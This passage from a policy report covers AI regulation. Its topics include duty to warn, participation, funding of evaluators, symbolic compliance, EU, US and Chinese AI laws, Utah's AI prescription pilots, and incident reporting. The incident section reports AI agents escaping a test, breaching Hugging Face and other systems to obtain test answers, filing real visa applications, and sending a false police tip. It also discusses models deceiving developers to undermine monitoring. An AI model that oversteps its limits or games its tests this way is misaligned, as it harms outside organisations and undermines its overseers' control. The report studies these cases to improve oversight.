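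The families must first persuade the courts that OpenAI owed a duty to people it had never dealt with. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. It reasoned that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". But a therapist has professional training and a personal relationship with the patient, while ChatGPT is a product with a huge number of users. Canadian courts have held that a bar may owe a duty to road users whom its drunk customers injure, but that the host of a private party generally does not, partly because a bar profits from selling alcohol and can watch how much people drink. OpenAI also earns money from its users and, in this case, had noticed the danger.

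The families must also show that a warning would probably have prevented the shooting. The police already knew the attacker from several visits to the home over mental health concerns, and had once removed guns, which they later returned. OpenAI can argue that one more report would have changed little, while the families can reply that a report of detailed talk of violence might have made the police treat the case differently.

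A broad duty to warn would seriously harm privacy. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 100 of whom are planning a killing. Its software flags 90 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users, or about 10,000 harmless people, including novelists and people describing a bad dream. If the company reported every flagged user to the police, fewer than 1% of the reports would concern a real plan.

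Human reviewers could greatly improve this. If they dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, the police would receive 81 real cases and about 100 false ones. But the reviewers would have to read the private conversations of about 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

Fear of being reported may also stop people from seeking help. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that US state laws imposing a duty to warn on therapists raised homicides by about 5%. Violent patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided treating them. A single estimate is uncertain, and people may treat a chatbot differently, but it is a reason to prefer a narrow duty that applies only when trained staff have found a credible threat of serious violence. After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring cases to the police and said that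 it would have reported the account under the new criteria. Without a law or a court ruling, it can change them again.

### Who takes part in decisions about AI?

Public participation aims to give people a say before a decision, for example through a summit, a union or a citizens' assembly, while evaluators, employees and courts mostly judge what a company has already done. In 2023, after a 148-day strike, the Hollywood writers' union won a contract under which studios cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them if any material they receive is AI-generated. The writers succeeded because the studios needed their work. A hospital staff union could use similar pressure to bargain over how many minutes a doctor has to check each AI-written note, which neither the doctor nor the patient can settle alone.

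New York City set up a task force in 2018 to advise on its use of automated decision systems, such as software that helps officials assign school places. The members included academics, campaigners and city officials. Some complained publicly that the city would not even give them a list of the systems in use. The task force's report in November 2019 offered general principles and a plan for a new city office, but did not assess any particular system. The members lacked information about the systems and had no power to withhold anything the city wanted.

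Seats at international summits have a similar weakness. The signatories of the 2023 communiqué complained that governments had invited only a small part of civil society, and admitted they could not speak for all the communities AI affects. They particularly wanted more people from outside the Global North. They also objected to treating a narrow section of the AI industry as the main experts on AI's risks.

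A citizens' assembly tries to represent the public by choosing members at random, usually adjusting for age, sex and region. The members hear from experts, discuss the subject for several days and make recommendations. In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council, it asked 60 residents to do this for AI. An assembly can show what ordinary people want after they have had time to think, but governments can ignore it, and it meets too briefly to monitor a company.

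Consumer groups and professional bodies can have more lasting influence. EU law lets approved consumer groups sue on behalf of many people over breaches of the AI Act, but they have less to enforce for now because the Act's duties on high-risk systems have been postponed. A medical college could issue guidance that doctors must check AI-written doses against what the patient said. Courts often consult such guidance when deciding whether a doctor was negligent, so a voluntary standard can acquire legal force. But professional bodies also represent their members, and may resist standards that would expose those members to more blame.

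### Money and access

Those who pay for independent scrutiny can influence what it covers. Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety research has come from a few technology investors. Two of the most important, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which signed the 2023 communiqué, has long accepted donations from technology companies. These ties give the groups a reason to disclose who funds them, though they don't prove that donors control what the groups say. Unions have a more independent income because it comes from their members, but they put those members' jobs first.

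METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but used free computing credits from the company. Transluce accepts computing power and workspace from OpenAI but no fee. Refusing payment protects an evaluator's independence but limits how many people it can hire. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm that sells AI services to businesses and governments. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Anthropic acknowledges that no settled funding system exists and aims to propose by mid-December how governments could help.

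Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank fees pay for some American examiners too, so industry money doesn't necessarily disqualify an evaluator. The important difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners, shorten their visit or decide what they may see. Examiners' powers also have to be used. Federal Reserve supervisors identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but, the Fed concluded in 2023, did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings don't affect decisions about frontier development.

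Even when companies control access, outside groups can catch mistakes and embarrass a company that hides them. But they are least reliable when a company most wants to keep something secret, because it can then restrict or end their access. For social media, the EU's Digital Services Act instead has a national regulator approve researchers who want data from very large platforms. A platform may object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but the regulator decides whether to change the request. A similar rule for frontier AI would let Anthropic or OpenAI argue for a redaction but leave the decision to the regulator.

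## How can regulators get care and not just paperwork?

A regulator can order a company to hand over its files, while evaluators and journalists usually have to ask. But a company can satisfy an inspector and still be careless, because no inspector can check everything that matters. Requiring a surgical checklist has had very different effects in different hospitals. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China have chosen different designs for their AI rules, and Utah is testing a combination of these designs with acne patients.

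### Why firms optimise what inspectors check

Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible signs of following a rule, such as a policy, a committee or a signed form, without the practice behind them. It seldom requires an intent to deceive. If inspectors ask a clinic for training certificates but never look at how doctors check AI-written notes, the clinic has a reason to spend its time on certificates, which protect it from a fine, rather than on the checks that protect patients. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when only some parts of a job can be measured, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. Weaker rewards can then produce better work overall.

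Officials may also come to accept symbols of compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws by writing policies and setting up grievance procedures. Judges increasingly treated these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

Some companies cheat on regulatory tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the emissions test and turned on full exhaust controls only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

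### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. At three points in an operation, the team pauses and confirms aloud details such as the patient's identity, the part of the body to be cut, and the number of sponges and instruments. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that deaths fell by almost half after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. *Surgical checklists*, a paper on the human side of their use, calls evaluations of the checklist "overwhelmingly positive" but notes that hospitals did not always use it well.

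From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. The hospitals reported using it in almost all operations. In a 2014 study, Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the study, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 procedures |
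| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Could chance explain the fall in deaths? | Unlikely (p = 0.003) | Plausibly (p = 0.13) |

The patient safety expert Lucian Leape argued that staff in Ontario had probably ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Nobody observed the Ontario operations, so this is an inference, but observers elsewhere have seen it happen. In a 2012 study at an American children's hospital, the records showed full compliance with the checks before the first cut. Observers watched 142 operations and never saw a team complete all 13 checks. Teams completed four on average.

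Ontario's hospitals also had less help than the eight in the 2009 study, where local leaders introduced the checklist, trained staff and received feedback. Each Ontario hospital introduced it in its own way, and three months may have been too short for teams to change how they worked together.

Another explanation is that Ontario had less room to improve, since its patients were already half as likely to die as those in the earlier study. Its results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. This range rules out an effect as large as the one in 2009, but not a smaller, useful one. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

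The 2009 study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and the staff knew that researchers were watching. Even with the checklist, only 57% of patients received all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked, up from 34%. It would be surprising if that change alone had halved the number of deaths.

Later studies are inconclusive. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 of them. In one American study, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths hardly changed. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a more favourable result from Scotland, where the checklist was associated with a 36.6% fall in surgical deaths and patients who had no surgery showed no similar improvement. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, so other parts of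 the programme may explain some of the fall. In South Carolina, deaths after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme and rose slightly at the others, but hospitals that volunteer probably care more about safety to begin with.

The checklist seems to help when teams actually carry it out, but a requirement to report its use does not ensure that they do. An inspector would learn more by watching ten operations than by counting ten thousand forms. In the clinic, an inspector could check the note-taker's log for signs of carelessness, such as a doctor signing a full page four seconds after it appeared. Clinics would soon learn to leave notes open for longer, so the inspector should also plant a few wrong doses in test notes and see how many the doctors catch.

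### Four regulatory designs

Detailed rules tell a company exactly what to do, such as fit seat belts in every car. They suit dangers that experts understand well, and small firms that cannot analyse risks for themselves. Inspectors can also check compliance cheaply. But the rules leave gaps, as at Chernobyl, and go out of date as technology changes.

A regulator can instead require an outcome and let each company decide how to achieve it. This encourages invention, but the regulator must be able to measure the outcome in time and trace it to the company responsible. New Zealand's building law of 1991 required, in effect, that houses keep water out, and gave builders wide freedom over how. Thousands of new homes leaked and rotted, but the damage often took years to appear, and by then some of the builders had gone out of business.

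Where a company understands its hazards much better than any official, the regulator can require the company to write a safety plan, which the regulator then reviews. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required each offshore operator to produce a safety case, a documented argument that its installation was safe enough. Some evidence suggests that compulsory planning changes behaviour. The economist Lori Bennear found that factories in US states that required plans for reducing toxic pollution cut their releases by about 30% more than other factories, although the effect faded after about six years.

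Safety plans can become symbolic too. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it as a paperwork exercise and assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for over 30 years.

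Responsive regulation concerns enforcement, so a regulator can combine it with any of these designs. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in 1992 that a regulator should start with persuasion and, if a company does not cooperate, escalate to warnings, then fines, and finally the loss of its licence. Companies that want to do right get help, and the threat of harsher penalties gives the others a reason to cooperate. The approach works best when the regulator deals with the same companies repeatedly. It is poorly suited to a danger whose first occurrence could be a catastrophe, because the harm may happen while the regulator is still trying persuasion.

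The threatened penalty must also be large enough to change a developer's decision. Suppose a developer could save $20 million by skipping some tests, with a 50% chance of being caught and a maximum fine of $1 million. Its expected fine is at most $500,000, so it would have no reason to run the tests except its conscience, its reputation or the risk of lawsuits.

### The regulator's own safety culture

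For many years, nuclear regulators treated safety culture as something that power companies needed and inspectors assessed. The accident at Fukushima changed this. McBride (2021), in *The Safety Culture of the Regulator*, describes work by regulators from seventeen countries at the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. The agency had published five principles for a regulator's own culture in 2016:

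- Leaders at every level put safety first, and make sure staff have the resources for the job.
- Every member of staff is personally accountable for setting a standard of safety, which can take moral courage.
- The organisation is open, and staff have ways to dispute its regulatory decisions.
- Staff work systematically and know where their role ends and the company's begins.
- The organisation keeps learning, partly by assessing its own culture and inviting outside reviews.

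Japan's regulators fell short of several of these before Fukushima. Several bodies shared the work, and it was not fully clear which could issue binding instructions without delay. The inspection programme was so rigid that inspectors had trouble investigating new problems. In the United States, congressional investigators found after the 737 MAX crashes that senior FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour. The FAA had already been warned in its own 2016 survey that senior leaders' handling of industry pressure was central to the agency's cultural problems.

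One method McBride describes is to send new inspectors to work at a nuclear site for a week or two, including a night shift in the control room. The site is outside the inspector's territory, and the regulator promises not to use the visit for oversight. The experience should help inspectors tell procedures that staff follow from ones that exist only on paper. The case for these methods, like much of the advice on safety culture, rests on practitioners' experience rather than a comparison of accident rates.

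Close contact also carries a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that we should expect this, because an industry has far more at stake in its own regulation than any individual member of the public. Capture can happen without bribery when officials hope for a job in the industry, depend on companies for information, or come to see problems as the companies do.

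When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, the US agency that oversaw rig safety also collected billions of dollars in oil and gas revenue. It had approved BP's plan for responding to an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The plan listed walruses among the local wildlife, though none live there, and gave the name of an expert to contact who had died years earlier. Evidently nobody at BP or the agency had read it carefully. After the explosion, the government split the agency to separate revenue collection from safety oversight.

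An AI regulator will be especially vulnerable to capture by the industry, because developers pay staff far more than governments do and hold most of the relevant information. Limiting how soon the regulator's staff can join a developer would help, as would publishing the reasons for its decisions. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in its negotiations with companies. These groups could then object when officials overlook a problem.

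### What AI laws now require

The European Union's AI Act combines several regulatory approaches. It bans some uses of AI. For high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, it requires developers to manage risks, document their systems and design them for human oversight. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the most serious risks, and those who sign a voluntary code of practice agree to explain in a written framework how they will do so.

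The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Technical standards were not ready in time, but the law firm Paul Weiss (2026) notes that the new dates will hold even if the standards are late again. The delay also gives developers a reason to release systems before the deadline. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, a system for a listed use that is on the market before December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified.

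Parts of the new package address symbolic compliance. A developer may decide for itself that a system with a listed use is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed to let such developers skip the EU's register, but Parliament and the member states kept the requirement, so regulators can at least see who has claimed the exemption. Under draft guidelines from the Commission, forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not be enough if the developer's marketing or examples point customers towards them. Paul Weiss explains that the developer has to exclude those uses "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all its materials.

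The ban on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent has been in force since 2 December. It also covers general-purpose image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. A written policy would therefore be a weak defence if a tester could repeatedly produce the images.

The Commission's AI Office also gained powers. It alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The amendments also clarify its powers to inspect remotely and on site, according to Orrick. Developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules.

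California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on company-written plans. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it protects the model from theft and how it uses outside assessors. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. No official has to approve the framework, whereas British regulators have to approve an offshore safety case. But the state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. A company that promises more therefore takes more legal risk, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

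New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027. It closely follows California's law. It sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers. If that office has enough technical staff, it could provide the scrutiny that California's frameworks lack.

China is preparing broader AI legislation but does not yet have a general AI law. Its current rules are detailed and focus on services for the public. Since 2023, many providers of generative AI have had to assess their service's security and file it with the authorities before launch. Under a Chinese standard, they test the model on questions it should refuse, many of them political, and it must refuse at least 95%. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions it should answer. This second requirement prevents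 a model from passing by refusing everything, though a developer can still train for the test.

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies must obey California's SB 53 unless a court or Congress overrides it. Federal agencies still apply older laws to particular uses of AI, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medical devices.

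| Jurisdiction | Main design | What deployers must do |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Detailed bans, required risk management, and company plans for the most capable models | For high-risk systems: follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |
| California (SB 53) | Published company plans, without official approval | Nothing |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Published company plans, with an office to assess developers | Nothing |
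| China (current rules) | Detailed rules, tests and filing before launch | Meet the same rules if they offer generative AI to the public, even on someone else's model |
| United States (federal) | No general AI law | Follow existing law for their sector |

Europe's law imposes the most duties on deployers, but its rules for high-risk systems may not apply to the clinic. The note-taker is probably high-risk only if it counts as a medical device, and software that only transcribes may not. The clinic would still have to support its staff's AI literacy under Article 4. In California, a separate law requires clinics to disclose when generative AI has written a clinical message to a patient, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. A clinic can avoid the disclosure by having a doctor click "approve", so this law's effect also depends on what counts as a review.

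### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah lets companies apply for "regulatory mitigation", a temporary exemption from particular state rules on agreed conditions. The National Law Review reports that earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients submit photos of their face and answer questions, and the software chooses from a short list of creams and gels. Automatic limits, which the state calls "hard stops", require it to refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

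Oversight loosens in three stages, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes them differently from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | State's AI office |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | A physician approves each prescription, for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
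| Review after release | A physician reviews decisions daily, in a stage covering 500 patients | Physicians review decisions weekly |
| Sampling | A physician checks a sample every week | Auditors check at least 10% every month, plus all reported harms and disagreements |

Whichever summary is right, the company has to follow the safety protocol attached to its signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The company writes a plan that officials review, and the pilot also requires a specific outcome. To leave the first stage, the software must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no hard stops. The pilot also resembles responsive regulation in reverse, since the company starts under the heaviest oversight and can earn lighter oversight.

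The office's duties include both protecting the public and fostering innovation, and the oil agency's failure is a reason to be somewhat wary of that combination. As a safeguard, the state's licensing division must also sign each agreement. The physicians on the medical board had a weaker position. In an earlier pilot, the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the pilot only once the system was live, and it wanted the pilot suspended immediately. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, had told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk.

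The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that outside clinicians had reviewed the plan and that a physician was still approving every renewal. It denied any financial interest and reminded the board that its role was advisory. The challenge still seems to have had some effect. The board now has a working group that sees proposals in advance. The office also removed two drugs from the list and tightened Doctronic's terms to require 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before any move to the next phase.

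### When should oversight loosen or tighten?

*ASCO AI in Oncology* reports Nolla's figure that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is a useful measure, but reviewers should decide before seeing the software's choice, because a physician who sees it first may simply accept it. The state also needs to know how often physicians agree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that clinicians in the Doctronic pilot agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If two good dermatologists agreed on only 90% of acne cases, a 95% threshold would partly reward the software for imitating its reviewers.

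A hundred patients are also too few to prove much. Software with a true physician-agreement rate of 93% would have about a 29% chance of matching physicians in 95 or more cases out of 100. The evidence on hard stops is even weaker, because only some patients should trigger one. If ten of the hundred should, software that misses a quarter of such patients on average would still catch all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). The state office writes of "hundreds of cases", which is better, but the quickest way to test hard stops is to give the software thousands of invented patients who are pregnant, under age or severely ill, including some who give misleading answers, before it treats many real ones.

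Before loosening oversight, the state should therefore want independent agreement across enough cases, a near-perfect record on invented patients, and follow-up of real patients to see whether their skin improved or the treatment harmed them. It should also want evidence that the pilot does some good, since there is little reason to accept even a small risk without a benefit. After about three months of Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefits.

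A severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach already brings back full physician review. A software update should also bring it back for a while, because the earlier results came from a different version. A fall in agreement or a run of queries from pharmacists should trigger it too. These signals matter because sampling is slow to find rare errors. If 5 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month contained a serious error, a random 10% sample would have only a 41% chance of including any of them. Reviewers would do better to check every case that came close to a hard stop and sample the rest at random.

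As oversight loosens, it becomes harder to tell who is responsible. Each prescription carries the name and licence of a supervising physician, who in the last stage may never have seen it. That physician could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had little power to prevent. The agreement reduces this risk by forbidding Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of use. The state also requires the company to insure itself or carry malpractice cover that includes AI.

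Utah is drafting a general law on clinical AI for its 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft bill separates software that waits for a clinician's decision from software that acts first. The draft also defines meaningful review, which requires a licensed professional to assess each result for the specific patient before it reaches them. Under this definition, a doctor who signs a stack of AI-written notes without reading them has not reviewed them, but inspectors would still have to find out which doctors do this.

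## How should AI incidents be reported, investigated and learned from?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted dangerously outside its intended limits. Inspectors see only a small part of what AI systems do, so regulators depend on others to report incidents. Incidents lead to safety improvements only if someone notices them, reports them, investigates the cause, shares the lesson with others who run the same risk, and fixes what went wrong. In 2026, AI agents from several frontier developers acted against outside organisations during tests, and the public learned of it mostly because the companies or their victims chose to disclose it.

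### Two cases from 2026

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recount that OpenAI revealed five days later that the agents were its own. They were built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks and had meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online and tried to obtain the answers to the test, which were on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited.

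In the second, milder case, Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on the State Department's website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and made it public in October, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

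### Noticing

A developer is usually best placed to notice an incident during its own tests because it holds the records, but it may still take months to do so. An Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency in June, and the company learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI gave notice only on 10 September, in a message to a general government inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

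Slow detection is harmful because a fault can repeat in the meantime. Nineteen of the 20 visa applications came about three months after the first, so catching and fixing the fault after the first one might have prevented nearly all of them.

Reporting deadlines do little about this, since they generally start when the company discovers the incident. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days from discovery, so a developer that takes 70 days to discover an incident can report it on day 85 and still meet the deadline. A developer that monitors its agents badly will also have less to report. Companies should therefore have a separate duty to look for incidents, and outsiders should be able to check whether they are doing so.

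Victims are sometimes the first to notice an incident, as Hugging Face was, but they may not know who operates the agent they have detected. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that several US banks say they cannot tell whether an AI agent that accesses a customer's data is rogue or working for the customer. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, proposes seven reforms, including more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator. Tracing reduces privacy if it also identifies the customer, so a bank should normally learn only which company operates the agent and how to contact that company.

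### Who has to report what

Several reporting channels now exist. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The two federal channels date from October 2026. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems, the White House demanded that AI companies report such incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026). The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had created five days earlier. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) A week after the demand, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

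| Channel | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who sees the report | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The developer, though the AI Office can demand information |
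| California (SB 53) | Frontier developers; the public may | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Nobody automatically |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Frontier developers | The same four kinds | 72 hours | A new state office | The developer, with the office monitoring |
| White House demand | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials | Law enforcement, if it chooses |
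| Voluntary US practices | Organisations that train or test advanced agents | Control incidents and near misses | None that binds | NIST, NSA and CISA, those affected, and the public | The developer |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harm or near harm involving AI | None | Everyone | Nobody; editors check and group the reports |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software searches the news | Incidents and hazards in news coverage | None | Everyone | Nobody |

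Congress has passed no law that penalises companies for ignoring the White House's demand for disclosure, though that demand sounds the strictest. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) quotes the task force as calling disclosure "not optional". The task force put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the reporting process. Before that, a company could reasonably have asked what it had to report and to whom. Developers do have a strong reason to cooperate, since the government is a customer and can put pressure on them in other ways. But a government can also drop an informal demand quickly.

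By contrast, anyone can search the two public databases, which include deployers and small developers as well as frontier companies. But they rely heavily on news coverage, so they miss incidents that never reach a journalist. Neither 2026 case would have appeared in them if OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic had kept quiet.

### Why California did not require a report on the breach

At a hearing on 10 August, a senior official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois have copied word for word.

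Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, either at least an injury or a catastrophe on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, depending on the category. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine its controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena compare the breach with each of these conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have just used every means they could find to finish the task. The test was designed to draw out hacking skills, but not an attack on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the breach fell far short of causing mass injury. They conclude that the law arguably did not apply, which is more cautious than the official's answer.

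Their deeper objection is that the definition makes a company answer questions before reporting that only an investigation can settle, such as whether a model meant to deceive anyone or how much a breach indicates about future catastrophes. A company that hasn't yet investigated can reasonably conclude that it need not report. SB 53 can also leave the state unable to tell whether receiving no reports means that no incident met the threshold or that somebody failed to report one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

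In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities. EU law defines serious incidents by their harm too, but the code of practice that OpenAI signed also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, for which a first report is due within five days. Neither the European nor the Californian rules would probably have required a report of the visa applications, because they injured nobody, damaged nothing and seem not to have involved deceiving Anthropic.

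They fit the US practices much better. These practices have the most useful definition of an incident, but they are voluntary. Under the definition, which NIST, NSA and CISA use, an agent causes a control incident if it does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby oversteps its operator's limits, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. Hoefer thinks this distinction is important because a hijacked agent and one that oversteps its limits unprompted can produce similar headlines but need different remedies. The guidance also covers control near misses, which are events that stopped short of an incident but created an imminent or foreseeable risk of one.

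GovAI would put a similar definition into law. Its first two proposed reforms would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models. The second reform is at least as important, because frontier developers usually run their strongest models in-house before anyone else can use them, often with fewer safeguards.

Lowering the threshold could overwhelm a small state office with minor reports. A developer running millions of agents may record thousands of minor breaches of instructions every week, too many for an official to read properly. Arnold and Llerena suggest matching the reporting burden to the severity of the event. A few grave events would need an immediate notice, with a full report once the company has dealt with the emergency, and the rest could go into periodic summaries. A similar federal bill, the AI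 Incident Reporting Act, would have developers file an initial report and supplement it later, according to Rep. Moran's office. Tiered reporting seems the right compromise, provided that someone outside the company occasionally samples the minor events to check how the company classified them.

The clinic's wrong dose would not fit any of the government channels in the table. The supplier of the AI note-taker is probably not a frontier developer, and writing "fifty" instead of "fifteen" is not a catastrophe. The doctor should report the error to the supplier first, because the supplier can fix the software and count how often the error occurs across all its customers. If the fault lies in the underlying model, the supplier should pass the report on to the model's developer. If a patient is harmed, the case belongs with the health regulator, which may already have a scheme for reporting faulty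 medical devices. A contract can require the supplier to acknowledge each report and say how it responded. This takes little effort and would give doctors a reason to report the next error.

### Investigating

The state laws require a report to contain little more than the date of the event and a brief summary. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed what such a summary leaves out: how hard it was for the agents to escape, whether the instructions pushed them towards cheating, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and how quickly it warned the victim. Without these details, nobody can tell whether the breach revealed an alarming tendency in the models, a badly built test or both.

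OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate some of this, and they published a report in late August. Their inquiry covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At the company's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, praised their work but said that it barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. The investigators thus studied the agents in some detail but left out the company's conduct, the part most relevant to safety culture. Under similar limits, investigators of the Potomac collision could have described the helicopter's flight path but not the FAA's decision to keep the route.

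California's attorney general has opened an investigation, and members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI with little success. An attorney general can compel a company to produce evidence, but usually to decide whether it broke the law, and other developers may learn more from a lawful mistake.

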